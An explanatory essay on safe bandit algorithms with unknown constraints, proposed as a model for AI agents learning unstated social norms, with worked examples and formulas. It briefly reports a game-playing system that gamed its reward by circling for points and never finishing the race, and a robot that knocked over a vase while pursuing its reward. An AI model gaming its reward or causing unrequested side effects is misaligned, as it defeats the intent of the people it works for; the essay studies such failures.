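# Safe bandits with unknown constraints as a model for AI agents learning unknown norms

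## What is a safe bandit, and in what sense is a norm an unknown constraint?

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees how well it turned out. It tries to do well over the whole run while still finding out which actions are good. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", and a gambler facing a row of machines without knowing which one pays best. A safe bandit adds a constraint that every action must satisfy, but that the learner does not fully know at the start.

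Engineers want such learners where experiments can do damage. A power grid operator, for example, may want to find the cheapest way to influence demand without any trial exceeding the grid's operating limits. For several versions of the problem, mathematicians have proved that a learner can start without knowing the limit, improve steadily, and, with a probability fixed in advance, never cross it.

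An AI agent that acts for a person seems to be in a similar position. Its user has asked for a result, but nobody has listed the many things the agent might do along the way that the user or other people would object to. For example, an agent tidying a shared folder should not delete a colleague's drafts, and one booking a trip should not tell the hotel about its user's illness. If unspoken limits like these behave like the constraint in a safe bandit, the theorems are useful here. Whether the limits do behave that way depends on what the theorems assume and what kind of thing a norm is.

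### A bandit with a limit

Suppose a tenant practises the trumpet at home. Her action each evening is her choice of how long to play and whether to use a mute. Her reward is how much better she plays the next day. This reward is noisy because sleep can also affect her playing. If the best action for an evening would bring 8 points of progress on average and the one she picks brings 6, she loses 2 points. Her regret is the sum of these losses over all evenings. She can't avoid regret entirely, because she has to try actions to learn how well they work. A good learning rule makes total regret grow more slowly than the number of evenings, so the average loss per evening shrinks towards zero.

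The neighbours add a constraint. The disturbance an evening's practice causes them is the constraint value, the most they would accept is the threshold, and the programmes that stay at or below the threshold make up the safe set. The safe set exists whether or not the tenant knows it. Regret is now measured against the best *safe* programme, so she incurs none by giving up the two-hour sessions that no neighbour would have accepted.

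Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, put the problem into symbols. An action $x_t$ is a list of $d$ numbers (for the tenant perhaps two, the minutes with an open horn and the minutes with a mute). After each action the learner observes a loss, which is a reward with its sign reversed:

$$\ell_t = \mu^\top x_t + \eta_t$$

Here $\mu$ is a list of $d$ fixed numbers that the learner does not know, and $\eta_t$ is random noise. The constraint is

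$$\mu^\top B x_t \le c$$

and the learner knows the matrix $B$ and the limit $c$ but, again, not $\mu$. The safe set contains every available action that satisfies this inequality. If $x^*$ is the best action in it, the regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu^\top x_t - \mu^\top x^*\right)$$

Suppose the tenant's constraint is that disturbance, at 0.5 units per open minute and 0.1 per muted minute, must not exceed 10. Then 20 open minutes are safe, as are 100 muted minutes, or 10 open and 50 muted, but 21 open minutes are not. If she knew the two rates, she could work out exactly which programmes are safe. She does not know them, so on the first evening, for most programmes she cannot tell whether they are safe.

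In this model the learner never observes the constraint value and learns about the limit only through its losses, which depend on the same $\mu$. This is unrealistic for the tenant, who would have to infer her neighbours' mood from her own progress on the trumpet. Other versions of the problem supply a separate signal. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) lets the learner ask for noisy feedback on the constraint itself, which may be the constraint value plus random error, or a yes-or-no answer whose odds depend on the value. The limit can also vary with context. The requirement is $f^*(\text{action}, \text{context}) \le 0$, and the learner initially knows only that the function $f^*$ belongs to a given class. This version is closer to the tenant's situation, because the same half hour of trumpet is fine on a Saturday afternoon but not at midnight.

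### Never, or not often

A learner can "respect" an unknown limit in more than one sense, and the difference matters a lot when the limit represents something people care about.

Amani and colleagues require the constraint to hold in every round, with high probability. The failure probability, δ, is the maximum allowed chance of any violation during the whole run. With δ = 0.05 and a run of 1,000 rounds, the learner has at least a 95 per cent chance of completing the run without a violation. Allowing a 5 per cent risk on each action would be a far weaker guarantee, with an expected 50 violations over the same run. One simple way to achieve the stronger guarantee is to limit the risk in each round to 1 in 20,000, because the chance of at least one violation cannot exceed the sum of the risks in each round. If a violation does occur, the guarantee does not limit how many there are in that run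 or how large they are.

Another body of work bounds only the total violation over a run of $T$ rounds. Sridharan and Yoo trace it to Mahdavi and colleagues, whose 2012 method kept the total to order $T^{3/4}$. Neely and Yu later achieved order $\sqrt{T}$ for constraints that change over time, and Yu and Neely achieved a bound that does not depend on $T$ for constraints that the learner knows. If the constant factor is 1 and each violation counts as one unit, a bound of order $\sqrt{T}$ allows about 32 violations in 1,000 rounds, and one of order $T^{3/4}$ allows about 178. The average violation per round falls towards zero as the run goes on, but a per-round guarantee allows no violations in a successful run.

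Sridharan and Yoo's sum is also lenient because constraint values are negative whenever the learner is inside the limit, so a quiet evening can offset a loud one. Budgets work the same way, since someone who overspends on Monday can economise on Tuesday. Amani and colleagues distinguish their own constraint from budget constraints because, under a budget, what the learner may do today depends on what it did before. Most norms do not allow this kind of offsetting. Someone who has been discreet for a month still may not read out a confidential letter.

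*Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* (Gillen, Jung and colleagues, 2018) is the bandit study that comes closest to modelling an unstated norm. Its learner must select similar individuals with approximately equal probability, but nobody can tell it what counts as similar. A regulator who "knows unfairness when he sees it" points out violations but cannot state the standard or say how far the learner has strayed from it. The algorithm's regret against the best fair policy grows as $\sqrt{T}$, but it keeps the number of violations to the order of $\log T$. If the constant is 1, that is about 7 violations in 1,000 rounds, compared with about 32 if violations also grew as $\sqrt{T}$. A plausible reason that some violations remain is that a learner who relies mainly on complaints finds the limit largely by crossing it.

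The guarantee an agent needs depends on the norm. People learn the right tone for a new office by getting it slightly wrong a few times, and an agent could presumably do the same with little harm. But nobody would accept seven deleted archives as part of learning. For serious cases like this, the per-round guarantee is the interesting one, but it also needs the strongest assumptions.

### Norms, preferences and written rules

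*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) uses "normativity" for the collective practice of classifying actions by whether they call for a sanction and punishing offenders. A norm is then a community's classification of behaviour as permitted or not, upheld by sanctions. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) counts as a sanction any utterance or action that conveys social approval or disapproval. Only disapproving sanctions matter for a constraint, and they range from legal penalties to silence at the dinner table.

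Under this definition, a norm need not prevent any harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take an example from ethnographers who lived among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a grill and keep the finished arrows warm. Much of this work does not improve the arrows, and on nine foraging trips the men carried 402 arrows and used 9. One man makes his arrows too long and with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he has no part in village life. Their response shows that the practice is a norm and not just a habit. A learner that inferred the limit from what makes a good arrow would get it wrong, because here the constraint does not follow from the reward.

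A norm is also different from a written rule, although the two often coincide. Leibo and colleagues call a norm explicit if people can state it in words, as with proverbs and laws, and implicit if they cannot put it in any standard form, as with how close to stand to someone in conversation. Even when a norm has been put into words, the text can differ from the norm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that whether a driver has broken a speed limit may depend on visibility and whether children were nearby, not just on the speedometer reading. Similarly, the tenant's lease may forbid music after ten while the whole building plays until eleven on Fridays. She needs to learn what people will in fact object to, and the lease is only evidence of that, though probably good evidence.

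An unstated preference, unlike a norm, belongs to one particular user, who expects an agent to respect it but has not expressed it. For example, a tenant's neighbour across the landing works nights and would rather she didn't play music at noon, though no one else in the building minds. The tenant can learn a lot about the building's norms from how other tenants behave, but almost nothing about this neighbour's preference. Leibo and colleagues draw a related distinction: norms govern dealings between strangers, while the expectations of family or friends grow out of their shared history, as when friends take turns paying for dinner. An agent that has worked for the same person for a year has obligations of both kinds.

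The boundary between preferences and norms is not always clear. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, treat learning preferences and learning norms as separate research programmes, the first about individuals and the second about durable patterns in a group. But they add that some preferences result from people working out how their community would respond. A user who does not want an agent to haggle with a shopkeeper may have absorbed the view that people do not haggle there.

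### Why the limit goes unstated

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, draws a distinction close to the one between reward and constraint in his post "Following human norms". According to the summary in the Alignment Newsletter's *Cooperative IRL as a definition of human-AI group rationality*, he argues that progress in AI will take care of what systems should do anyway, so work on preventing catastrophe can concentrate on what they should not do. Shah suggests that systems learn what is forbidden by inferring the norms people follow, while other proposals define it in advance, for instance by penalising side effects. He expects norms to be easier to learn than human values, since people pick up norms quite well, and the approach resembles how societies already restrain their members. He also thinks that norm inference probably works well only in groups of agents, whereas a system could learn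 a single person's values from that person alone.

If norms mostly forbid actions, they leave many policies open. Twenty minutes of trumpet, an hour with the mute and an evening of silence all satisfy the building's norms, and only the reward ranks them. A safe bandit has almost exactly this structure, which is the best reason to take the comparison seriously. The comparison does not fit norms that require action, such as helping an injured person in the street, because an agent violates them by doing nothing.

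Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use an argument from economics and law to explain why nobody just lists the limits. A complete contract would specify what is owed in every possible state of the world. Writing one is routinely impossible because the parties cannot foresee everything, drafting takes time and money, and no court can verify some circumstances. For example, a promise to deliver a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday does not cover the case where a hurricane destroys the crop. They argue that reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the system learned to circle around the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

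Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a robot that learned to carry boxes across an empty room. When it is put to use, a vase stands in its path. The robot is rewarded only for moving boxes, so it knocks the vase over. A person hired on the same terms walks around it. Her contract is just as incomplete, but she interprets it in light of law and custom, and she can predict the consequences of breaking the vase, such as having to pay for the damage, a bad reputation with other employers, or embarrassment. They describe her common sense as "about what actions society will sanction". It also helps her recognize exceptions. If the boxes hold medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody would mind her breaking the vase, unless it is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods. Any constraint that captured this would have to depend on context as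 well as on the action, as Sridharan and Yoo's does.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call it a conjecture that aligning AI will always require such outside norms. It is harder to dispute the narrower point that an instruction can be sincere, careful and well rewarded and still omit the limits its author expects others to observe.

Part of this picture is out of date. Leibo and colleagues object that the older literature imagined an agent that knew nothing except its reward function, whereas a language model has already learned that a stray phone is more likely to have an owner than a sweet wrapper is, and someone can tell it in plain words to behave as a human janitor would. In bandit terms, an agent built on such a model starts far ahead of one without this knowledge because it has fewer candidate constraints to rule out. It still has to learn what training could not supply, such as the customs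 of one office or the sensitivities of one user, and it is most likely to violate an unstated limit in these areas.

### The comparison, item by item

Some of the parallels below already appear in papers on bandits. The others are an analogy drawn here, and they need more defence.

| Safe bandit | Agent among people | Origin of the parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Success at the task | Bandit literature, extended here |
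| Constraint value | Degree of objection | Drawn here |
| Threshold | The line of the impermissible | Bandit literature |
| Known safe default | Fallback behaviour, such as asking or waiting | Drawn here |
| Measurement | Human reaction | Bandit literature |

For the reward, Amani and colleagues name humans as an example of an unknown environment and mention showing advertisements to users with unknown preferences. An agent's success at a whole task takes longer and is less clear-cut than a click on an advertisement. For the threshold, Sridharan and Yoo give fairness as an example of an unknown constraint, and the lay summary of *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* adds following laws and regulations. In the work of Gillen and colleagues, a human regulator's reaction serves as a measurement.

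It is more doubtful that objections come in degrees. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a rule as a binary classification, violation or not. If that were right, an agent would get no warning as it neared the line. Treating objection as a quantity assumes that people show mild disapproval before they object strongly, which is often true but is an empirical claim, not part of the mathematics. Sridharan and Yoo state that learning without violations is impossible unless the learner is given some actions that are guaranteed to be safe. For the tenant, staying silent is a safe default, but the theory does not establish what would be one for an open-ended agent, which chooses its own sequence of actions in varied settings with no fixed list of options.

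Norms also change, while the constraint in the formal model above stays fixed for the whole run. Shah worries that powerful AI will change technology quickly enough to require new norms, which a system trained to follow the old ones may fail to create or adapt to. Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, likewise considers static documents such as constitutions insufficient and wants systems that can follow changes in what people accept.

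For the guarantees to mean anything for an agent, the comparison has to survive these questions:

- Is there an action, or a way of behaving, that everyone concerned already accepts before the agent has learned anything?
- Can the agent extend what it does in small steps, each of which tells it something about the next?
- Does the norm have a form that a limited number of unknown quantities can describe, and does the agent know that form?
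- Do people's reactions, including their silence, carry enough information about where the line is?
- Will the line stay put for as long as the agent needs to find it, and is it the same line for everyone affected?
- How much useful work must the agent give up while it is still unsure?
- Does a long task break up into separate choices, each of which is safe or unsafe by itself?

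## How does a learner stay inside a limit it has not been told?

A learner can avoid crossing an unknown limit by doing only what is safe under every limit it still considers possible. Suppose the tenant thinks her neighbours will tolerate 20, 40 or 60 minutes of trumpet, but doesn't know which. Twenty minutes is safe in every case, so she plays for 20. If their reactions over the next few weeks rule out 20 as the limit, she can play for 40 without knowing whether the limit is 40 or 60. This works only if the true limit is on her list at the start and the evidence never leads her to rule it out.

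Safe bandit algorithms do the same with infinitely many cases. The confidence set contains the parameter values still compatible with the data. The certified set contains the actions that satisfy the constraint under every one of those values. As data come in, the confidence set tends to shrink and the certified set to grow.

### Safe-LUCB, step by step

Amani and colleagues call their algorithm Safe-LUCB, for "safe linear upper confidence bound". The only unknown in its constraint $\mu^\top B x \le c$ is $\mu$. The learner knows $B$ and $c$, an upper bound $S$ on the length of $\mu$, an upper bound $L$ on the length of any action, and a number $R$ that limits the noise (roughly, extreme values are at least as rare as under a bell curve with standard deviation $R$).

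The bound $S$ is enough to make some actions safe before any data arrive. The learner considers every vector $v$ that $\mu$ could be and keeps the actions that would be safe even for the worst of them:

$$\mathcal{D}^w = \{x : \max_{\|v\| \le S} v^\top B x \le c\} = \{x : \|Bx\| \le c/S\}$$

The two forms agree because the worst $v$ points in the same direction as $Bx$ and has the full length $S$. Suppose the tenant's two unknown disturbance rates form a vector of length at most 1, and the limit is 10. She may then choose any programme with $\sqrt{\text{open}^2 + \text{muted}^2} \le 10$. This allows 10 open minutes or 10 muted ones, although the neighbours would accept 20 open or 100 muted.

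For the first $T'$ rounds, the learner draws its actions at random from this starting set, because repeating one action would teach it only about that action. After a month of playing without the mute for ten minutes every evening, the tenant would know a good deal about the open horn and nothing about the mute. Random draws cover every direction, and Amani and colleagues prove that, with high probability, once the phase is long enough, the information about even the least explored direction grows in proportion to $T'$. In a case they simulate without the random phase, regret grows at a clearly worse rate.

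From then on, the learner begins each round by estimating $\mu$ from all the losses so far:

$$\hat\mu_t = A_t^{-1} \sum_{\tau=1}^{t-1} \ell_\tau x_\tau, \qquad A_t = \lambda I + \sum_{\tau=1}^{t-1} x_\tau x_\tau^\top$$

This is a version of least squares, the method commonly used to fit a line through points. The estimate is the vector that minimizes the total squared error of its predictions plus a penalty of $\lambda$ times its own squared length. The penalty keeps the estimate sensible when there is little data. The matrix $A_t$ records how much the learner has tried in each direction. With only one unknown number, the estimate is $\sum \ell_\tau x_\tau / (\lambda + \sum x_\tau^2)$.

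Around the estimate the learner draws its confidence set:

$$\mathcal{C}_t = \{v : \|v - \hat\mu_t\|_{A_t} \le \beta_t\}, \qquad \beta_t = S\sqrt{\lambda} + R\sqrt{d\,(\log n_t + \log \tfrac{1}{\delta})}$$

Here $n_t = 1 + L^2(t-1)/\lambda$, which grows linearly with the number of rounds, and $\|u\|_A = \sqrt{u^\top A u}$ is a length that gives more weight to differences in directions with more data. The set is therefore an ellipsoid that is narrower in directions the learner has tried more. The radius $\beta_t$ increases slowly. With two unknown numbers, $R$, $S$, $L$ and $\lambda$ all equal to 1, and $\delta = 0.01$, it is 4.7 in round 10 and 5.8 in round 1,000. Over the same period, if the learner keeps trying large actions in all directions, $A_t$ grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, and the ellipsoid becomes about eight times narrower in every direction.

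The certified set follows directly. If $\mathcal{D}_0$ is the set of all available actions,

$$\mathcal{D}_t^{S} = \{x \in \mathcal{D}_0 : v^\top B x \le c \text{ for every } v \in \mathcal{C}_t\}$$

Finally, the learner picks an action from this set:

$$x_t = \arg\min_{x \in \mathcal{D}_t^{S}} \; \min_{v \in \mathcal{C}_t} \; v^\top x$$

Among the actions certified as safe, the learner picks the one that could have the lowest loss under some parameter value in its confidence set. It therefore assumes the worst value in the set when checking the constraint and the best when estimating the loss. Too much optimism about the loss leads to one disappointing round, which corrects the estimate, whereas too much optimism about the constraint leads the learner to break it before the estimate can be corrected.

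### Why every round is safe at once

The safety proof relies on the fact that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the true $\mu$ lies in the confidence set $\mathcal{C}_t$ in every round $t$. After the initial random phase, the learner plays only actions $x_t$ that satisfy $v^\top B x_t \le c$ for every $v$ in $\mathcal{C}_t$. If $\mu$ is in the set, then $\mu^\top B x_t \le c$, so the action is safe. The probability $1 - \delta$ covers all rounds together, however many there are. Actions in the random phase are safe for any $\mu$ that the bound $S$ allows, so their safety does not depend on the confidence set.

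The safety guarantee also doesn't depend on how the learner chooses within the certified set. It would hold even if the learner chose at random or repeated one certified action forever. The purpose of the optimistic rule is to keep regret down. This separation would be useful for an AI agent, because someone checking the agent's safety could look only at how it builds the certified set and ignore how it ranks the actions inside.

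The fact that the proof relies on is harder to establish, because textbook confidence intervals usually assume that the experimenter fixed the design in advance, whereas a bandit learner decides what to try next based on what has just happened. If the neighbours happen to be irritable on the two evenings when the tenant uses her mute, she may put it away and never collect the data that would correct her impression. Safe-LUCB takes its confidence set from *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, in which Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári report that overlooking this dependence led to mistakes in several earlier papers.

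The fact also has to hold in every round. Splitting $\delta$ among the rounds, as in the earlier calculation, would ensure this but make the confidence set wider than necessary. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues avoid the split with an argument that is easiest to understand in terms of gambling.

A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and plays a game in which no bet has a positive expected gain. The chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 100 units is at most 1 in 100. If it were higher, a gambler who quit on reaching 100 would end up with more than 1 unit on average, which is impossible in such a game. In the proof, the "wealth" is a quantity calculated from the noise and the actions so far, and the confidence set can miss $\mu$ only if this quantity has passed $1/\delta$. The preprint version, *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011), makes the quitting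 rule explicit by stopping at the first round in which the bound fails, and shows that the chance of ever reaching such a round is at most $\delta$. The gambler may choose each bet after seeing all earlier results, so the learner may choose its actions that way too.

### A constraint with its own parameter

Safe-LUCB can learn about its limit from its losses only because the reward and the constraint depend on the same $\mu$. Many norms have no such link to reward. The Awá man with the bright feathers learned his community's rule by being mocked, and could not have learned it from how well his arrows flew.

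Moradipari, Amani and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information*, give the constraint a parameter of its own and let the learner measure it separately:

$$r_t = \theta^\top x_t + \xi_t, \qquad \mu^\top x_t \le c, \qquad w_t = \mu^\top x_t + \zeta_t$$

Now $\theta$ determines the reward and $\mu$ determines only the constraint. After each action, the learner receives a reward $r_t$ and a reading $w_t$ of the constraint value, both noisy. It fits two least-squares estimates, one to the rewards and one to the readings, and builds the certified set from the second. Writing $V_t$ for the matrix that Safe-LUCB calls $A_t$, the certified actions are those that satisfy

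$$\hat\mu_t^\top x + \beta_t \|x\|_{V_t^{-1}} \le c$$

The left side is the highest constraint value that any $v$ in the ellipsoid gives to action $x$, so the learner does not need to check each $v$ separately. This value is an estimate plus a safety margin, which is wide for actions unlike those the learner has tried. If the tenant has mostly practised with the open horn, an hour with the mute may have a low estimated disturbance and still fail the test.

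Safe Linear Thompson Sampling also chooses differently among certified actions. It adds a random perturbation to its reward estimate and plays whichever action looks best under the perturbed estimate. This randomness makes it try a variety of actions, so it needs no separate phase of random play. The perturbation must be larger than in an ordinary bandit because the certified set may leave out the best safe action early on. Moradipari and colleagues show that a sufficiently inflated perturbation makes up for this often enough. When they instead ran the optimistic rule on the certified set with no random phase, it generally did poorly, because optimism about reward alone did not lead the learner to expand the set.

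This version is closer to the situation of an agent among people. An assistant that reorganises a shared folder may do the job very well, but it needs a second source of information to learn whether the colleagues minded. The applications that Moradipari and colleagues mention are medical trials, recommendation systems and power grids, so the extension to norms is an analogy. But *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh, 2023), which uses the same kind of constraint and noisy readings, gives a plainly social example of a limit that is uncertain and applies in every round, namely sensitive topics in a recommendation engine.

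Hutchinson and colleagues also suggest a method that chooses the kind of action first and then its amount. The learner forms an optimistic set of everything that *might* be safe, by subtracting the margin from the estimate instead of adding it, and finds the most promising action in that set. It then scales this action down until it is certified. An assistant working this way might decide that correcting dates looks like the most useful kind of help, and correct two of them where it would eventually like to correct twenty. The method keeps the per-round guarantee, but it requires every available action to exist in smaller versions. This works for correcting dates but not for deleting a contract, because deleting half of it would not be a more cautious version of the same action.

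### An assistant that makes changes unasked

An invented example shows how the certified set expands. An assistant works on a user's documents and sometimes makes unrequested changes, such as fixing a date or renaming a file. In each session, it chooses how many of these changes to make, $x$. The user's objection is $a \cdot x$ and must not exceed 1. The assistant knows that $a$ is at most 1, so one change is safe. The true value of $a$ is 0.2, so the user would accept up to five.

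Suppose the assistant makes one unasked change per session and gets a reading of the user's objection each time. For simplicity, assume its estimate of $a$ is exactly right and the confidence radius is $1/\sqrt{\sum x^2}$. The largest value of $a$ it must still allow for is then 0.2 plus the radius, and the certified limit is 1 divided by that value.

| Sessions with one change | Confidence radius | Largest plausible $a$ | Certified limit |
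|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (no data) | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 4 |

The certified limit rises quickly at first and then very slowly. Certifying 4.5 changes would take 2,025 sessions, and certifying 4.9 would take 60,025. The assistant never certifies 5, because that would require knowing $a$ exactly.

The assistant can go faster by using what it has already certified. After 12 sessions with one change each, two changes are safe. A session with two changes adds 4 to the sum of squares, compared with 1 for a session with one change, and 12 sessions with two changes certify three. After another 38 sessions with three changes each, the assistant may make four. This takes 62 sessions in total, compared with 400 when it stays at one change per session. Larger actions are more informative here because they produce a larger objection while the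 noise in the reading stays the same.

The same procedure gives a sensitive user more protection. If the true $a$ were 0.9, the assistant would never certify a second change, however long it worked. It would keep making one change per session, which is right for that user.

Treating the estimate as exact ignores the luck in the readings. With 25 readings and a radius of 0.2, a confidence set that contains the true value of 0.2 can have its centre anywhere between 0 and 0.4. If the readings made the user look completely indifferent, with an estimate of 0, the largest plausible $a$ would be 0.2 and the certified limit would be 5. If they made the user look touchy, with an estimate of 0.4, the limit would be 1.7. The certified limit goes above 5 only when the confidence set does not contain the true value.

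The example also simplifies the radius, which really has $\beta_t$ in place of the 1 in the numerator, where $\beta_t$ depends on the noise, the number of unknowns and $\delta$. If $\beta_t$ were about 5, the assistant would need 25 times as many sessions at one change each, so it would wait 625 sessions for a certified limit of 2.5. A real assistant could also make only whole numbers of changes, and some kinds of change would bother people more than others. Most importantly, the example assumes that objection is proportional to the number of changes, that the user's tolerance stays fixed, and that each session yields a numerical reading of it.

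### Averages and single outcomes

Both algorithms constrain an expected value, such as $\mu^\top x$, so what they guarantee in practice depends on where the noise comes from. If the noise is measurement error, as when a mildly annoyed user describes the annoyance badly, the expected value is what really happened, and the guarantee covers the event itself. But if the same change really does annoy the user far more on some days than on others, the guarantee covers only the average over those days.

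The difference is largest close to the limit, where a reward-seeking learner will tend to end up. At five changes, the assistant's expected objection is exactly 1. If the actual objection varies symmetrically around that average, it will exceed 1 in about half of all sessions, even though the assistant has kept to the constraint throughout.

Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, deal with this by constraining the realised cost. In their main example the action is a drug dose. The reward is how well the drug works, the cost is its toxicity, and a higher dose increases both the average toxicity and its variability. They require the toxicity that actually occurs to stay below a threshold $\tau$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$ in each round. A dose $\alpha$ given to a patient with characteristics $X_t$ meets this requirement if

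$$g(\alpha)\left(\mu^\top X_t + \kappa\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}\right) \le \tau$$

where $g(\alpha)$ is the known effect of the dose and $\kappa$ limits the noise. The second term in the brackets is an extra margin for bad days. No amount of data removes it, because it allows for variation in the outcome and not for ignorance of $\mu$.

In experiments covering ten thresholds, the algorithm exceeded the threshold in 0.02 per cent of rounds, or 2 in 10,000. A comparison algorithm that constrained only the expected cost exceeded it in 13 to 24 per cent of rounds. The comparison algorithm was working as designed, because its constraint did not apply to individual outcomes.

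Suppose the assistant's user varies in the same way, so that the objection in a session is $x$ times a quantity that averages 0.2 and has $\kappa = 0.1$. If the actual objection must stay at or below 1 in 99 per cent of sessions, the formula allows just under two changes, even for an assistant that knows $a$ perfectly. The formula has to cover every permitted noise distribution; for a bell curve, the limit would be about 2.3. The faster route to four changes is also unavailable, because when the noise grows in proportion to the action, a larger action is no more informative than a small one.

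Some guarantees are weaker still. Hutchinson and colleagues describe a 2021 approach by Pacchiano and colleagues in which the learner sets a probability for each action and picks one at random, and the constraint only has to hold on average. The assistant could then toss a coin between making one change and making eight. The expected objection would average 0.9, which is within the limit, although it would be 1.6 if the coin chose eight changes.

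Which version is right for a norm depends on what people object to. For a habit that mildly irritates colleagues, the average is probably what matters. When an agent sends messages in people's names, a harmless average would probably not console someone whose message went badly wrong.

### What δ does and does not cover

In Safe-LUCB and Safe Linear Thompson Sampling, $\delta$ is the failure probability for a whole run. Dragazis and Pacchiano instead apply $\delta$ to each round's outcome and use a separate $\delta'$ for errors in estimating $\mu$.

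A $\delta$ that is small for one run may still be large for a company with many users. At $\delta = 0.01$, the expected number of runs with at least one violation could be as high as 10,000 in a million. The true number could well be lower, because a confidence set that misses the truth by overestimating the user's sensitivity causes no violation. The expected number also doesn't show how the failures are spread. If the runs are independent, the failures will be scattered fairly evenly, but if they share the same readings, as copies of one system might, the same expected number could come from a 1 per cent chance that all million fail together.

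If a million users all live under one norm, the assistant could in principle pool their reactions into a single estimate, and there would be one run with one failure probability $\delta$. If the constraint is each user's unstated preferences, the unknown parameter $a$ differs between users, so the assistant can't use what it learned about one person to certify an action as safe for the next, and a million users make a million runs.

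In theory, a much smaller failure probability requires only a moderately wider margin. In the earlier calculation with two unknown numbers and 1,000 rounds, $\beta_t$ was 5.8 at $\delta = 0.01$. To keep the chance of any violation in a million runs below 1 per cent, each run would need $\delta = 10^{-8}$, a million times smaller, which would raise $\beta_t$ to 8.1 and widen the margin by 40 per cent.

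A guarantee that strong deserves suspicion because it accounts only for unlucky data. It holds only if the noise is as well behaved as the learner assumes, the constraint has the assumed form and the initial bounds are right. For anything involving people, the chance that one of these assumptions is false is surely greater than one in a hundred million. If the true $a$ were 1.5, outside the range the assistant assumed, the first change it made without asking would break the limit, whatever the value of $\delta$.

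## Why must one safe action be known in advance, and what could it be for an AI agent?

The assistant that made unrequested changes to a user's documents could make its first change only because it already knew that $a$ was at most 1. It could not have checked this beforehand, because it learned about the user's limit only from how the user reacted to its changes.

The same problem faces any learner with a per-round guarantee:

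1. The guarantee covers the first round as well as the later ones.
2. Before the first round the learner has no data, so it knows only what someone has told it or built into it.
3. If that is nothing, then for every action there is some possible constraint that forbids it.
4. The learner has to do something in the first round. Doing nothing counts, because a constraint can forbid that too.

Any first action therefore breaks the constraint in at least one of the cases the learner has not ruled out, so nobody can guarantee that the action will be safe.

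Choosing at random doesn't remove the need for a known safe action. A learner with ten options must give at least one of them a probability of 10 per cent or less. If that option is the only safe one, the learner's first action will be unsafe with a probability of at least 90 per cent.

Khezeli and Bitar (2020), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, treat the need for prior knowledge as obvious and move directly to the extra assumption they need. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, call a known safe action "absolutely necessary" because their constraint applies from the first round. A per-round guarantee requires someone to supply this knowledge in advance, whereas a learner that only has to limit its total number of violations can learn from a bad first step.

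### Where the missing knowledge goes

The known safe action in Safe-LUCB is easy to overlook. Amani and colleagues assume that the limit $c$ is positive and that the zero action is available, along with small actions in every direction around it. The zero action has constraint value $\mu^\top B \cdot 0 = 0$ whatever $\mu$ is, so it is always safe and has slack $c$. For the tenant, an evening with no open minutes and no muted minutes causes no disturbance, whatever the rates are. This holds only because the formula has no constant term, which amounts to assuming that, in the real world, doing nothing bothers nobody.

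Khezeli and Bitar explicitly assume that the learner knows one safe action in advance, which they call the baseline. Every action must have an expected reward of at least $b$, and the baseline's expected reward is at least $b_0$, which is higher than $b$. They have clinical trials in mind, where an action is a mixture of treatments and the baseline would be the best mixture found so far. At first, their algorithm combines the baseline with randomly chosen alternatives, in proportions that keep the expected reward above $b$.

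Suppose the baseline scores at least 10, the floor is 8, and an untested mixture might score as low as −10. A blend of 90% baseline and 10% untested mixture will score at least 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, so the learner may try it. A blend with more of the untested mixture might fall below the floor.

Khezeli and Bitar point out that a learner can always construct a baseline if it knows a bound on the unknown parameters, because the bound gives a worst-case reward for any action. But the floor then has to be below that worst case, so a learner that knows only a loose bound can guarantee very little. In the example, a doctor who knew only that no mixture scores below −10 would need a floor lower than −10, which is too low to protect anyone.

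Pacchiano and colleagues relax the requirement in a more useful way. Their method requires a default known to be safe, but the safety margin can be unknown. The learner can estimate the margin by repeating the default for a while and measuring its cost. For example, a company that sends app notifications could start from its current strategy if it knows that few customers find this annoying enough to opt out.

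The learner needs slack between the default and the limit to try anything new. Khezeli and Bitar call this difference, $b_0 - b$, an exploration budget. If the default sits exactly on the limit, any nearby action might exceed it, so the learner can only repeat the default, which teaches it nothing about the alternatives. In the notation of Pacchiano and colleagues, the default causes harm $c_0$, the limit is $\tau$, and a more ambitious action might cause as much as $V$. The learner can safely go a fraction $(\tau - c_0)/(V - c_0)$ of the way from the default to that action. If the tenant's current routine causes 6 units of disturbance, the limit is 10 and the new routine might cause 26, she can go a fifth of the way. If her current routine already causes 9.9, she can go only 0.6 per cent of the way.

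Even a default action that stays well within the safety limit is not enough when the actions are unrelated. Pacchiano and colleagues note that in a bandit whose arms share no structure, playing the safe arm doesn't reveal whether the others are safe, so the learner can't try any of them without risking a violation. They therefore require, much as Hutchinson and colleagues do, that the learner can move gradually from the default towards every other action.

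### Four candidates

None of these papers proposes a default action for an AI agent acting among people. Natural candidates seem to be doing nothing, refusing, stopping midway and copying someone trusted.

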